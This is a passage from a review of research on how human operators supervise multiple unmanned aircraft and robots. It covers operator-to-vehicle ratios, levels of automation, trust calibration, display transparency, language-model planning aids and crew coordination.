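Civil operators are aiming for much smaller numbers. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) describes a simulation by NASA and Wisk, an American company developing aircraft that fly themselves. One supervisor on the ground oversaw three aircraft flying fixed routes between two airports in the San Francisco Bay Area, among conventional traffic. The supervisor handled both routine flights and problems, and talked to air traffic controllers, who used their existing procedures. The researchers measured how quickly supervisors replied to controllers, how long tasks were delayed, and supervisors' awareness and workload. Ryan gives no results, so the test shows that the industry is seriously considering three aircraft per supervisor, but does not yet show that this ratio works.

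The radio could be the tightest limit in that job. A controller expects a prompt answer, and a supervisor can hold only one conversation at a time. If two calls arrived together, one would have to wait, even if all three aircraft were flying perfectly.

Some delivery companies have one pilot watch up to ten drones. Small delivery drones fly short, repetitive routes and carry no passengers, and their pilots mostly respond to exceptions. That makes the job more like Porat and colleagues' health monitoring task than their three separate missions.

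In the United States, Part 107, the basic rules for small commercial drones, prohibits one person from flying more than one at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration can waive this if the applicant shows that the operation would be safe. In August 2025, it proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, which would shift some responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. A waiver covers a particular operation, so the number of drones per pilot it allows one company doesn't show how many another company's pilots could supervise with different drones and software.

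### What the numbers count

These figures look like answers to one question, but they count different things:

| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Olsen and Wood | 5 to 9 | Planning robots moving at an average moment, out of 18 |
| Porat and colleagues, health monitoring | 15 | Aircraft that operators could watch for faults before they felt overloaded |
| Porat and colleagues, separate missions | 3 | Aircraft in a test that seven of ten operators abandoned |
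| Xu and colleagues | 5 to 10 | Drones that pilots could supervise, in the researchers' judgement, without losing awareness |
| NASA and Wisk, as described by Ryan | 3 | Aircraft that the researchers assigned in advance |

The amount of automation also differs between experiments. In a review of earlier experiments, Porat and colleagues report that one person could control four or five vehicles when the automation asked for approval before acting, and eight to 12 only when it acted unless the person objected. The experiments differed in other ways too, so automation may not explain the whole increase.

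Some experiments don't provide enough work to reach the operator's limit, a problem Olsen and Goodrich call task saturation. For example, a maze with two targets needs at most two robots, however good the operator is. Xu and colleagues' largest fleet had the same problem. Such experiments could underestimate how many vehicles one person can supervise, while a four-minute session could overestimate it because the operator has no time to get tired or bored.

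To compare two workstations fairly, researchers would have to use the same mission, standard of performance and length of session for both, then add vehicles until performance fell below the standard. Olsen and Goodrich recommend something similar, plotting performance against the number of robots until performance stops improving, but warn that the method takes many trials. The number of trials may be why so many studies report a number from only one fleet size.

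### Is the ratio the wrong target?

In 2007, Peter Hancock and colleagues questioned whether researchers should be pursuing more vehicles per operator. According to Porat and colleagues, Hancock's group argued that people are very adaptable, so a well-designed demonstration may well show one person controlling several aircraft. That would show it is possible, but not whether it is a good way to do the job. If designers pursue a higher ratio anyway, the number they can achieve will depend on the circumstances.

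John Senders defended the idea of one person controlling several machines, but he thought researchers should study the individual operator only when that person is the bottleneck. He argued that if people and vehicles form one flexible team, the ratio between them becomes irrelevant. The two sides disagreed about how much one person can do, but neither thought mission staffing should be based on a single number.

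How many vehicles one person should supervise also depends on how much each extra vehicle adds. Porat and colleagues cite a mathematical study of similar city missions in which the first two aircraft added most of the value and those beyond the fourth added almost nothing. Few such missions would need a workstation that let one person control eight aircraft. Extra drones are more useful to a delivery company, because each one can carry another parcel.

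The ratio of vehicles to operators is still useful for estimating staff costs, but it is misleading when designers try to maximise it. Suppose one operator with three aircraft searches 9 square kilometres an hour and misses 5% of the people there, while another with five aircraft searches 12 square kilometres an hour and misses 30%. If people are spread evenly, the second operator finds fewer of them per hour, because 70% of 12 is 8.4, compared with 8.55 for 95% of 9. The second search also costs more to run and leaves the rescue team less sure that an area is empty.

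Porat and colleagues settled on a flexible rule for missions like theirs. Each operator normally controls two aircraft and takes a third when needed, or supervises up to six if the aircraft cover related areas. This leaves some spare capacity for when several aircraft need help at once.

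## How much should be left to the automation, and what should it reveal?

One operator can supervise more vehicles if the software acts without waiting for an answer, but the operator has fewer chances to catch its mistakes. When the software in the walker search marks a shape in aircraft C's video, it could leave the next step to the operator at a low level of automation, or send B for a closer look and report it afterwards at a high level, with other levels in between. The best-known scale of levels comes from a 1978 report by Sheridan and William Verplank on undersea vehicles.

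A single scale doesn't show which part of the work the machine is doing. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four functions that a designer can automate separately:

| Function | Little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The operator aims each camera | Software aims the cameras |
| Analysing it | The operator studies the video | Software marks shapes that may be people |
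| Deciding | The operator chooses which aircraft to send | Software chooses |
| Acting | The operator steers the aircraft there | The autopilot flies it there |

Dividing automation into four functions makes it harder to rank whole workstations by how automated they are. For example, a workstation that marks shapes very well but never suggests which aircraft to send has more automated analysis, but less automated decision-making, than one that marks shapes badly and then automatically sends an aircraft.

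Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that such problems make levels a poor guide to real systems. They cite a US aviation report on several airlines that based their policies on a simple ranking of levels. The airlines later dropped the ranking because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit it. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. The workshop is weak evidence, but the airline example is stronger because the airlines had used the ranking in service. This criticism applies less to the four functions, because a designer can use them as a checklist without ranking anything.

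The levels of automation for related tasks also have to be compatible. Porat and colleagues describe a simulation by Calhoun and colleagues in which software helped people assign camera tasks to aircraft and then plan the aircraft's routes. People did both tasks better when both had the same level of automation, apparently because they found it easier to keep track of what the software was doing.

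### Asking first or acting unless stopped

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval, whereas under management by exception it acts unless the operator stops it. The two differ most when the operator is too busy to answer, because the action then goes ahead only under management by exception.

A simple calculation shows when each is better. Let q be the share of proposals that the operator doesn't answer in time, and p the share of proposals that are wrong. Under consent, an unanswered good proposal costs a delay, D. Under exception, an unanswered bad proposal costs the harm of a wrong action, W. The average costs per proposal are

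consent: q × (1 − p) × D

exception: q × p × W.

Exception is therefore better when W ÷ D is less than (1 − p) ÷ p. If 5% of proposals are wrong, that limit is 19. The software should go ahead with sending B to look at a possible sighting, since looking at a sheep may be five times as bad as looking at a real sighting late. It should ask before bombing a building, because bombing the wrong one is far more than 19 times as bad as bombing the right one late. q appears in both lines, so a busier operator makes both arrangements worse without changing which is better.

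The calculation assumes that operators who answer always judge correctly and that they check proposals equally carefully under both arrangements. In Cummings and Mitchell's strike experiment, operators destroyed more targets by mistake when the computer acted unless they vetoed it, which gives reason to doubt this. Accepting a machine's advice without enough checking is called automation bias.

Ruff and colleagues compared management by consent and management by exception with manual control. According to Porat and colleagues, participants used simulated remote vehicles to find targets, and the researchers also varied the quality of the software's advice. People performed clearly better with management by consent than with management by exception or manual control, possibly because having to approve each proposal made them look at it.

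This need not contradict the review in which one person handled more vehicles under management by exception than under management by consent, because that review measured how many vehicles people handled, not how well they did the job. Ruff and colleagues compared the two arrangements within one experiment, which is better evidence for choosing between them, though their result may not hold for software that is right more often.

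How often the automation proposes new plans also matters. Cummings, How and colleagues note in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that automated planners are faster than people at choosing routes and sharing out vehicles, but may not cope with unexpected events. An operator can compensate for this weakness only if there is time to think. In an experiment that Porat and colleagues describe, frequent replanning overloaded the people supervising a mixed team of vehicles, and overall performance got worse. For example, if a planner offers a new plan every 30 seconds and the operator needs 20 seconds to check it, checking takes up two thirds of the operator's time.

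### Do people cope worse when more capable automation fails?

If the software plans every route for an hour and then crashes, the operator must take over four aircraft without having chosen where any of them are going. An operator who had planned the routes would know why aircraft B was in the eastern gully. Over months without practice, the operator may also get worse at planning routes, which would make the next crash harder to handle.

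According to the theory of the lumberjack effect, more automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but reduces awareness and makes performance worse when it fails. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) explains the name with the saying that a higher tree falls harder.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the theory with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Linda Onnasch led in 2014. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. For each one, the researchers ranked the conditions by how automated they were and by how people did, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is

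tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

A tau of 1 means that every increase in automation raised the result, and −1 means that every increase lowered it. The averages were:

| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
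| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the theory predicts, though the one for workload was just short of statistical significance. In the six experiments where the extra automation helped people choose an action as well as analyse information, the average tau was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The researchers concluded that people who choose actions themselves are better prepared to take over. If so, the software in the walker search should mark shapes but let the operator choose which aircraft to send.

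That advice rests on less evidence than the −0.90 suggests, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. All nine experiments that measured performance after a failure were also too short to show any loss of skill over months.

Jamieson and Skraaning object that people who do such work for a living are scarce in the meta-analysis. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and Jamieson and Skraaning list what those four found as automation increased:

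| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel planning aircraft routes | Worse | Not measured | No reliable change |
| Military personnel supervising strike aircraft | No reliable change | Not measured | No reliable change |
| Air traffic controllers | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Airline pilots | Better | Not measured | Not measured |

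The first two rows concern operators of several aircraft, and neither shows the expected routine benefit. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence for the theory but isn't strong evidence against it. The meta-analysis treated two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly, so a small experiment tends to show no change whatever the true effect. The second row appears to come from Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, which had three people at each level of automation.

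In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the theory on experts by having licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how crews handled failures.

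Wickens and colleagues raise five objections to this experiment:

- The automation never failed. It guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, and the failure was a valve that didn't close.
- The awareness test asked which readings were important, not what they currently were.
- Crews' own ratings of how far the automation left them out of touch did follow the theory.
- Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect an effect on how they handled failures.
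- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off.

The most damaging objection is about what failed. In the walker search, the equivalent would be stopping an aircraft's motor to test whether people depend too much on the route planner. A working planner should help the operator deal with the stopped motor, so more automation could easily improve the result. The objection about the awareness test is also reasonable, since an operator can know that battery levels matter without knowing that B's is at 15%. However, the small number of crews can't explain away the rise in awareness, because that result was positive.

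In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answer each objection and maintain their doubts that the laboratory results hold in complex work. However, in *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. tested experts in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation and report confirming some of those results.

Both sides claim somewhat more than their evidence supports. The meta-analysis shows a trade-off mostly among students doing tasks they had just learned. The nuclear experiment shows that experts can gain awareness from automation that keeps working. Neither study shows what happens when experienced vehicle operators lose an automated planner they rely on. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex work.

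Even if the trade-off is real, more automation can still be the better choice. Suppose a better planner lets the operator search 5% more ground on an ordinary day, but 60% less on a day when it fails. The operator still searches more ground on average if the planner fails on fewer than about one day in 13. That gain might not justify using the planner if a failure could cause a collision.

### A convoy with an automated assistant

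*The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) tested the RoboLeader software for the US Army. Thirty people each played the commander of a convoy of three vehicles: their own crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone. They had to keep the vehicles a set distance apart and change the route when a message or an obstacle required it. At the same time, they watched camera feeds from all around their own vehicle and clicked on armed people and vehicles.

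Everyone completed three missions, each designed to last 25 to 40 minutes, with a different level of automation in each:

- Manual: the commander paused and restarted vehicles to keep them spaced, and planned new routes.
- Semi-autonomous: RoboLeader kept the vehicles spaced.
- Fully autonomous: RoboLeader also proposed new routes, which the commander could accept, change or reject.

The "fully autonomous" level was therefore management by consent where routes were concerned. The averages were:

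| Measure | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False alarms per mission | 2.43 | 3.23 | 2.40 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

People found more targets with either level of help than with none, and they rated their workload lower with each increase in help. The differences in awareness and false alarms were not statistically reliable, although Wright and colleagues discuss the extra false alarms at the middle level as a real effect.

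Eye tracking suggests why the second step didn't help people find more targets. When RoboLeader took over the spacing, the share of time people spent looking at the map fell from 37% in the manual missions to 19%, while the share spent on the main forward camera view rose from 26% to 36%. Both figures barely changed further when RoboLeader also proposed routes. Spacing needed constant attention, but new routes came up only a few times in a mission. To free operators to search video, designers should probably first automate the tasks that repeatedly make operators look away from it.

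Wright and colleagues also suggest that too much automation can make skilled people disengage. They split participants evenly by their score on a spatial orientation test. The higher-scoring group found the most targets at the middle level of automation, but with full automation it found only about as many as the lower-scoring group. The lower-scoring group found more targets with each increase in automation.

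The pattern is fragile because each group had only 15 people, and dividing participants by a second test of spatial ability did not produce a similar one. The benefit for people with weaker spatial skills looks more useful. In the manual missions, the lower group answered 57% of the awareness questions correctly, compared with 84% for the higher group, but with RoboLeader the gap nearly disappeared.

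If automation helps some people more than others, its level could vary from person to person. Porat and colleagues describe work by Wilson and Russell on adaptive automation, which changes its level during the task. This appeared to offer greater benefits when Wilson and Russell tuned it to the individual operator rather than to the group average. Wright and colleagues describe no missions in which RoboLeader failed or proposed a bad route, so the Army experiment can't show how much performance would suffer at any of these levels if the automation broke down.

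### Calling a play

Another approach lets the operator choose how much to delegate each time. The idea comes from team sports, where a coach calls a named play and the players already know their parts. Christopher Miller and colleagues adapted it for unmanned aircraft in 2004. The operator names a plan, the software fills in the details, and the operator adjusts any that look wrong.

Frost, Ruff and Behymer (2022), in *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, describe a US Air Force research station called IMPACT that works this way. One operator defends a military base with aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. If the operator calls a play to watch a building from the air, three pieces of software respond:

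1. One recommends a vehicle, based on travel time, fuel and other factors.
2. Another plans the best route to the building, avoiding areas where flying is forbidden.
3. A third follows the play's progress and alerts the operator if, for example, the vehicle will arrive late.

In the walker search, the operator might call "closer look" on a sighting. The software would propose vehicle B and a route, and the operator could replace B with D after noticing that B had nearly finished searching its valley. An operator in a hurry could accept the whole proposal. The operator still decides that the sighting needs a closer look, which should help with awareness if the meta-analysis's finding about choosing actions is correct.

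Plays work less well when none of them fits the situation. Porat and colleagues describe a related station on which pilots could switch between four kinds of control, from steering by hand to calling plays. The approach looked promising, but pilots wanted more flexibility, including a way to mix kinds of control within one task. For example, a pilot might want the software to fly the route while they chose the altitude.

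Frost and colleagues studied IMPACT's task list, which shows what needs doing, how urgent it is and who is responsible. Twelve people worked with a human teammate and 12 with an automated one. On average, they rated the list 4.38 out of 5 for general look and feel, 4.46 for putting tasks in the right order and 4.42 for making the next steps clear.

Despite these high ratings, participants complained that important details were hard to find. They had to open a separate window to see how much of a task was complete, so an operator with ten tasks would have to open up to ten windows to find one that had stalled. Participants also wanted to see more easily which plays belonged to which task and how the work was divided.

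Frost and colleagues redesigned the list, putting a bar under each task with a section for each step that fills in when the step is finished. A task and its plays now share a colour, and each teammate's tasks have their own column. These changes follow the proximity principle, but the researchers had not yet tested them. Their ratings cover how the list looked and worked, but don't show whether people accepted the planner's good advice and rejected its bad advice.

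### Trust that matches reliability

Trust is well calibrated when it matches the machine's reliability. An operator who trusts the machine too much will accept bad plans, and one who trusts it too little will waste time redoing good ones.

Calibrating trust is hard because one system can deserve different amounts of trust for different things. Suppose the software examines 500 shapes, one of which is the missing walker. It marks a person 90% of the time and wrongly marks 2% of everything else. With about ten false marks, any one mark has only about an 8% chance of being the walker. The operator should doubt each mark but still check them all, since someone who learns from the false marks to ignore the software is likely to miss the walker. The operator should also keep watching the unmarked video, because the software has a 10% chance of leaving the walker unmarked.

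Wright and colleagues asked participants 22 questions about how easy RoboLeader was to use and how much they trusted it. The average score was about 125 out of 154. Scores did not correlate with targets found, false alarms or workload. High trust was reasonable if RoboLeader's advice was good, but the survey can't show whether participants would have noticed bad advice.

To measure calibration, researchers have to include some bad plans and count how many good and bad plans people accept. Suppose people accept 95% of good plans and 60% of bad ones. A better display would lower acceptance of bad plans without lowering acceptance of good ones. A display that lowered both equally would only have made people more suspicious.

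### What the machine should show

Transparency is how much a machine shows about what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. If the software proposes sending aircraft B, it could add that B is the closest aircraft with enough battery, and that sending it will leave a third of its valley unsearched. The operator can then check those reasons against information the software may lack, for instance that the rescue team has already walked that valley.

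Making automation more transparent can improve performance. In his 2021 talk, Wickens cited an experiment with an imperfect aid for air traffic controllers as evidence. But every explanation takes time to read. Cook and Smallman also warn against adding automation to monitor the other automation, which gives the operator another system to watch.

Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, try to control the amount of detail. They are developing a display at the German Aerospace Center for fighter pilots who manage several drones. Planning software proposes missions, and the pilot chooses between them. With help from military pilots, the researchers arranged the information about a plan in five layers:

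- the expected success of the whole mission
- how well the plan meets the objectives, and how risky it is
- tasks, timing and use of resources, and who or what is at risk
- how well the aircraft and weapons can perform
- the state of individual parts, such as engines.

The pilot always sees the top three layers, with problems in yellow or red, and can open the other two by selecting an icon. If a new missile site makes the current plan dangerous, the display shows two alternatives beside that plan. One might complete more tasks, while the other is safer for the drones.

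The design puts progress and problems on the main screen, which is what IMPACT's users asked for. But its summary figures could mislead. In one example, a plan meets 60% of the objectives and has a risk level of 80%, and the display gives it a 40% success rate. Ernst and colleagues say the success rate combines the other two figures, but they don't give a formula. An ordinary average would fit, since 60% for objectives and 20% for safety (100% minus the 80% risk) average 40%. By that method, a plan that met every objective but was certain to lose the drones would score 50%, which a pilot might take for an even chance of success.

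A transparent display should therefore make clear what its percentages measure. Pilots helped Ernst and colleagues develop this one, but fighter pilots had not yet evaluated it.

### Language models in the planning chain

A language model could let the operator state a goal in ordinary words instead of choosing from a list of plays. The operator might type "search the gullies east of the road, and keep one aircraft near the rescue team", and software would turn this into tasks for each aircraft. The model could also draft the plan, but the plan would then need to be checked.

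Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, describe a system in which the language model only translates people's intentions into a structured internal format and helps them review evidence. Other trained models propose actions, and a separate set of rules blocks any action that breaks a fixed limit. A tested physical model or algorithm then confirms the remaining actions, and a person can override the result.

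Grosvenor and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found language models were often unreliable as planners on their own. Models have improved a lot since then, so that finding is a weak reason to limit them now. Grosvenor and colleagues also argue that a model checking its own plan, or one trained in a similar way, may have the same blind spots as the plan's author, whereas a rule that aircraft must stay 50 m apart does not. This argument doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

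In the multi-aircraft version of GURU, the operator would set goals, general courses of action and limits for a whole team. Grosvenor and colleagues tested it in simulated contests between two forces. They counted a run as a success if at least half of one side's aircraft reached the target area. Early in training, the learned controller succeeded in none of 256 new scenarios. By the end of training, it succeeded in 48%, and in 43% of a second set.

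In a separate comparison, another round of training raised the success rate from 56% to 70%, but it also raised the share of scenarios with a collision from 2.1% to 3.9%. The fixed rules did not prevent this because they did not cover the distance between aircraft. The controller treated closeness as one penalty to weigh against others. Grosvenor and colleagues say separation needs to become a hard limit with its own check. A system with a rule-checking layer can still be unsafe in ways its rules do not cover.

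They also simulated teams of 200 aircraft, mainly to measure computing speed. One graphics processor made about nine updates a second for each aircraft in a single team. This shows that the software can keep many aircraft moving in a simulation, but it doesn't show that a person could supervise them. Grosvenor and colleagues note that in the OFFSET trials, where one person supervised about 100 robots, the operator's measured workload repeatedly passed the overload threshold.

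The multi-aircraft tests measured only the software, with no human operators, so they do not show how well people would notice a mistake in the translation. If the language model turned "east of the road" into the wrong set of gullies, every route could satisfy the safety rules and every aircraft could fly perfectly while searching the wrong place. Only the operator could catch the mistake, and only if the display showed the search area clearly.

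## How should people and machines coordinate as a team?

A second operator in the search for the walker might notice that the aircraft were searching the wrong gullies. The two operators could also split the aircraft, with one taking A and B and the other C and D. But each would then know less about half of the search, and they would have to spend time updating each other.

### One operator or a crew

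Porat and colleagues compared lone operators with crews in a simulated surveillance mission. Experienced military operators watched a building from the air, reported every vehicle that came or went, and followed suspicious ones. Each crew had as many operators as aircraft. Some lone operators had extra tools for guiding the cameras, but none of the crews did.

| Measure | 2 aircraft, crew of 2 | 2 aircraft, one operator | 2 aircraft, one operator with tools | 3 aircraft, crew of 3 | 3 aircraft, one operator with tools |
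|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed exits | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed entrances | 3% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Repeat reports of the same vehicle | 15% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| Time to settle into the mission | 10 min | 6 min | 2 min | 13 min | 3.5 min |

With two aircraft, the crew missed about as many vehicles as one person did, and its members found the work so calm that it was boring. With three aircraft, the crew of three missed a smaller share of vehicles than one person did. The difference of two percentage points was statistically significant, but it took two extra people, and the crew needed 13 minutes to settle down. Repeat reports can also do harm, because two reports of one walker in the hills could look like reports of two people and lead the rescue team to split up.

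Crews of four talked constantly and often repeated reports. One reason may be that the number of pairs who have to keep each other informed grows faster than the crew. A crew of two has one pair, a crew of three has three, and a crew of four has six.

Porat and colleagues conclude that a crew does better than one operator unless the tasks are similar or the cameras cover overlapping areas. Their results only partly support this. All the aircraft watched the same building, so their areas presumably overlapped, yet the crew of three still missed fewer vehicles than one operator. The evidence about unrelated tasks comes from the earlier test, in which seven of ten operators gave up on three separate jobs, but no crew attempted that test. A crew would probably have done better because each member would have had only one job, but the experiments don't show by how much.

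Another of their studies divided the work by type instead of by vehicle. A ground robot drove along a border fence at 7 km/h for about an hour and met 100 problems, such as obstacles in its path or hazards on the fence. In the first arrangement, one person drove while another watched the fence. In the second, one person did both. In the third, one person only watched, but for five robots at once.

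| Measure | Driver and observer, 1 robot | One person doing both, 1 robot | One observer, 5 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify an obstacle | 4 s | 7 s | 5 s |
| Obstacles missed | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| Time to identify a hazard on the fence | 3 s | 9 s | 4.5 s |
| Hazards missed | 2% | 5% | 3% |

Watching five fences was easier than watching one fence and driving. Porat and colleagues attribute this to the added difficulty of switching between different kinds of work. The same three people did the second and third tests, so practice may have helped in the third, but it's unlikely to explain why they coped with five times as many cameras.

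Working as a pair added a delay, because an observer who saw a hazard had to tell the driver, who then had to stop the robot. At 7 km/h, the robot travels about 2 m further for each second of delay. A stop button for the observer would remove that delay, though the driver would need to know who had pressed it.

### Handing over a vehicle, a camera or a target

Crew members also have to pass work to each other. According to Porat and colleagues, a handover can disorient the operator, reduce their awareness of the situation, add to their workload and make conversation within the crew less efficient.

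What the new operator needs to know depends on what they are taking over. Suppose the operator of C and D sees a figure walking towards the area that A and B are searching. There are at least three ways to keep watching it:

- Hand over the vehicle. The other operator takes control of C, and needs to know its route, battery level and any faults as well as what it is following.
- Hand over the camera. The other operator aims C's camera while the first keeps flying C, so the two have to agree on every change of position.
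- Hand over the target. The other operator finds the figure with B's camera, and each keeps their own aircraft. They have to make sure that they are looking at the same person.

The crash at Nogales followed a handover of the vehicle in which the controls on the two consoles didn't match. Handing over only the target avoids that danger, but it may fail if B can't see the figure. Porat and colleagues developed Castling Rays, an aid that shows operators which aircraft has the best view of their target at any moment. They consider it probably their most successful tool for handovers. In the hills, it could show that a ridge was about to hide the figure from C but not from B.

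The way crew members communicate also affects how soon the new operator can act. In one experiment in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) had 20 three-person crews fly a simulated drone, with half speaking over an intercom and half typing. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message. Performance did not differ reliably between the two groups, but shorter delays were associated with better scores. A typed message stays on the screen, so a busy operator can read it later, but speech is better for urgent warnings.

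### Saying where something is

A person handing over a target has to tell someone else where it is. Suppose a rescuer stands south of a farmhouse, facing north, and sees the walker to the right of it, which is east. Aircraft C is north of the farmhouse with its camera facing south, so east is on the left of its picture. An operator who looks to the right of the farmhouse in that picture will search the wrong side. If C were west of the farmhouse, the walker would be behind the building.

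"East of the building" means the same place to the rescuer and the operator, but the rescuer has to work out which way east is, and the operator has to find east in the video. A shared map with north at the top makes this easier. If one of them marks the walker's position on it, neither has to describe where the walker is.

Wickens, Mifsud and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating the Costs of Spatial Transformations With a Situation Awareness Augmented Reality*, tested a display of this kind for soldiers who direct pilots to targets. These soldiers must also tell the pilot where nearby people are so the pilot can avoid them. The soldiers usually look across the ground from a low hill or building, while the pilot looks down from a different direction.

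Forty students took the soldiers' place in a virtual reality simulation. They viewed four objects, such as a truck and a hangar, from the north, south, east or west. They then chose the correct description from four options, such as "the gas station is two units south of the hangar." In half the trials, they also had an overhead picture, as if from a drone, with north at the top.

The overhead picture cut the average time from about 30 seconds to 21 and raised accuracy from 85% to 90%. The direction people faced affected their speed only when they didn't have the picture. They were then slower if they weren't facing north, which fits the extra time mental rotation takes. Without the picture, they were also about 10 percentage points less accurate when they looked from 10 degrees above the horizontal than from 20, because the lower view makes distances along the line of sight look shorter.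 The overhead picture almost eliminated this loss.

Nobody in this experiment had to speak to a pilot, so it shows that people can find a correct description sooner with a shared kind of map, but not that a pilot would understand that description sooner. An overhead picture might help even more in a real conversation if the pilot had the same one, because both people could check that they meant the same building.

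### Matching knowledge or good communication?

Two theories explain why some crews coordinate better than others. According to the theory of shared mental models, members of a good crew have matching or compatible knowledge of the task and of each other's jobs. For example, an operator who knows that a colleague can't accept aircraft C without its battery level will send that reading without being asked.

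Team members don't need to know exactly the same things. Compatible knowledge can be enough, according to *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026), a review of 51 publications on controlling ships remotely and similar work. The operator of C may need to know only that the other operator is following a path, not every turn in it.

Team members can also share knowledge that is wrong. Josten discusses the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad*, which collided with a tanker in 2018. He suggests that the bridge team had settled on a mistaken picture of the situation and looked for information that confirmed it. If so, closer agreement within the team would not have helped. The theory therefore has to cover the accuracy of the crew's shared picture as well as the agreement among its members.

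Cooke and her colleagues developed the other theory, interactive team cognition. In this theory, a team's thinking consists of its members' communication and coordination, so researchers should study those directly instead of adding up what each member knows. Two operators may both know that a handover requires the battery level, but the handover will still go badly if neither sends it in time. Josten's example of a communication breakdown is the 2017 collision between the American destroyer *Fitzgerald* and a container ship. The bridge team and combat information centre on the *Fitzgerald* communicated poorly, and the destroyer failed to give way.

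Crews that communicate more don't necessarily perform better. In a second experiment by Cooke and colleagues, also with 20 crews, those that sent more messages tended to score slightly lower (correlation −0.34), though with so few crews this could be due to chance. Josten proposes a stricter test for whether an exchange counts as team thinking. The exchange must contain information about the task, another member must use that information, and the exchange must change the crew's understanding, plan or coordination.

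The theories are hard to separate because both predict that good crews will share information before anyone asks for it. One explains this by what members know, while the other treats the sharing itself as the crew's skill. Cooke and colleagues collected some relevant evidence in the second experiment. After the first and last of five missions, they asked each crew member how closely pairs of terms such as "altitude" and "zoom" were related. They used the answers to measure how similar and how accurate the members' knowledge was.

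The crews' performance improved over the missions, and observers' average rating of their coordination rose from 1.74 to 3.08 out of 5. The crews' knowledge did not become reliably more similar or more accurate. This favours interactive team cognition only slightly, because the crews had trained for an hour and a half before the first mission and may already have learned most of what the questions measured. The researchers also listed one term twice and left another out, so they had to discard some answers.

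A better test would vary knowledge and communication separately. Some crews could learn each other's jobs but have to use a fixed set of messages at fixed times. Others could learn only their own jobs but include a member who always passed on information at the right moment. Researchers could also swap members between equally well-trained crews. The new crews should do about as well as the old ones if matching knowledge is what matters, but worse at first if the skill lies in how particular people work together.

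### Designing for who depends on whom

Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) wrote *Two Chapters of Technical Report* for a NATO group on unmanned vehicles. They suggest that theories of how people work with each other might better describe operators who work with vehicles as a team. Human-machine teaming takes up this idea as a design approach in which people and machines adjust to each other's work towards a shared goal.

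Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues turned it into a method called coactive design. The designer breaks a job into steps and asks who can do each one, how reliably, and how the other party could help. Some help is essential, because neither can do the step alone. Other help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable. The designer then works out what each party has to see or control for that help to be possible. For a closer look at a sighting, the analysis might begin like this:

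| Step | Who can do it | How the other could help | What the workstation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a shape in the video | Software, with some misses | The operator can search where the software does badly | A display of the areas the software couldn't check |
| Decide whether it is a person | Operator | Software can find earlier pictures of the same place | A way to ask for them |
| Choose an aircraft | Either | The operator may know that the rescue team has already searched a valley | A proposed choice that the operator can change |
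| Fly there | Software | The operator may know that a helicopter is coming | A visible route, and a way to close off an area |

These needs fall into three groups. Each party must be observable, so the other can track what it is doing; predictable, so the other can plan around it; and directable, so the other can influence what it does. All three apply to the operator as well as the software. For instance, if the operator radios the rescue team that B will stay in the gully, a planner without this information may send B elsewhere.

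Coactive design adds to levels of automation by covering what happens around each step, which is useful when the machine can do most of a step but not all of it. However, each kind of help may require another control or display, and a workstation that supported every kind would be hard to use, so the designer still has to decide which are worth supporting.

Johnson's group used the method for its winning entry in a 2013 robotics competition run by DARPA. The win shows that the method can contribute to a very good system, but the teams also differed in software and skill, so the win doesn't measure how much the method contributed.

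*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* lists similar requirements and adds common ground, the shared understanding that lets people communicate briefly. It also warns that showing a pilot all of the machine's information can add to workload. Being observable therefore has to mean showing what the other party needs at that moment.

### Software in the pilot's seat

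Cooke and colleagues tested how well software could serve as a member of a drone crew. The crew had to photograph targets during 40-minute missions. The navigator told the pilot about the next target and any limits on speed and height. The pilot and photographer then agreed on a speed and height that suited the camera. After taking the picture, the photographer told the others whether it was good enough to move on.

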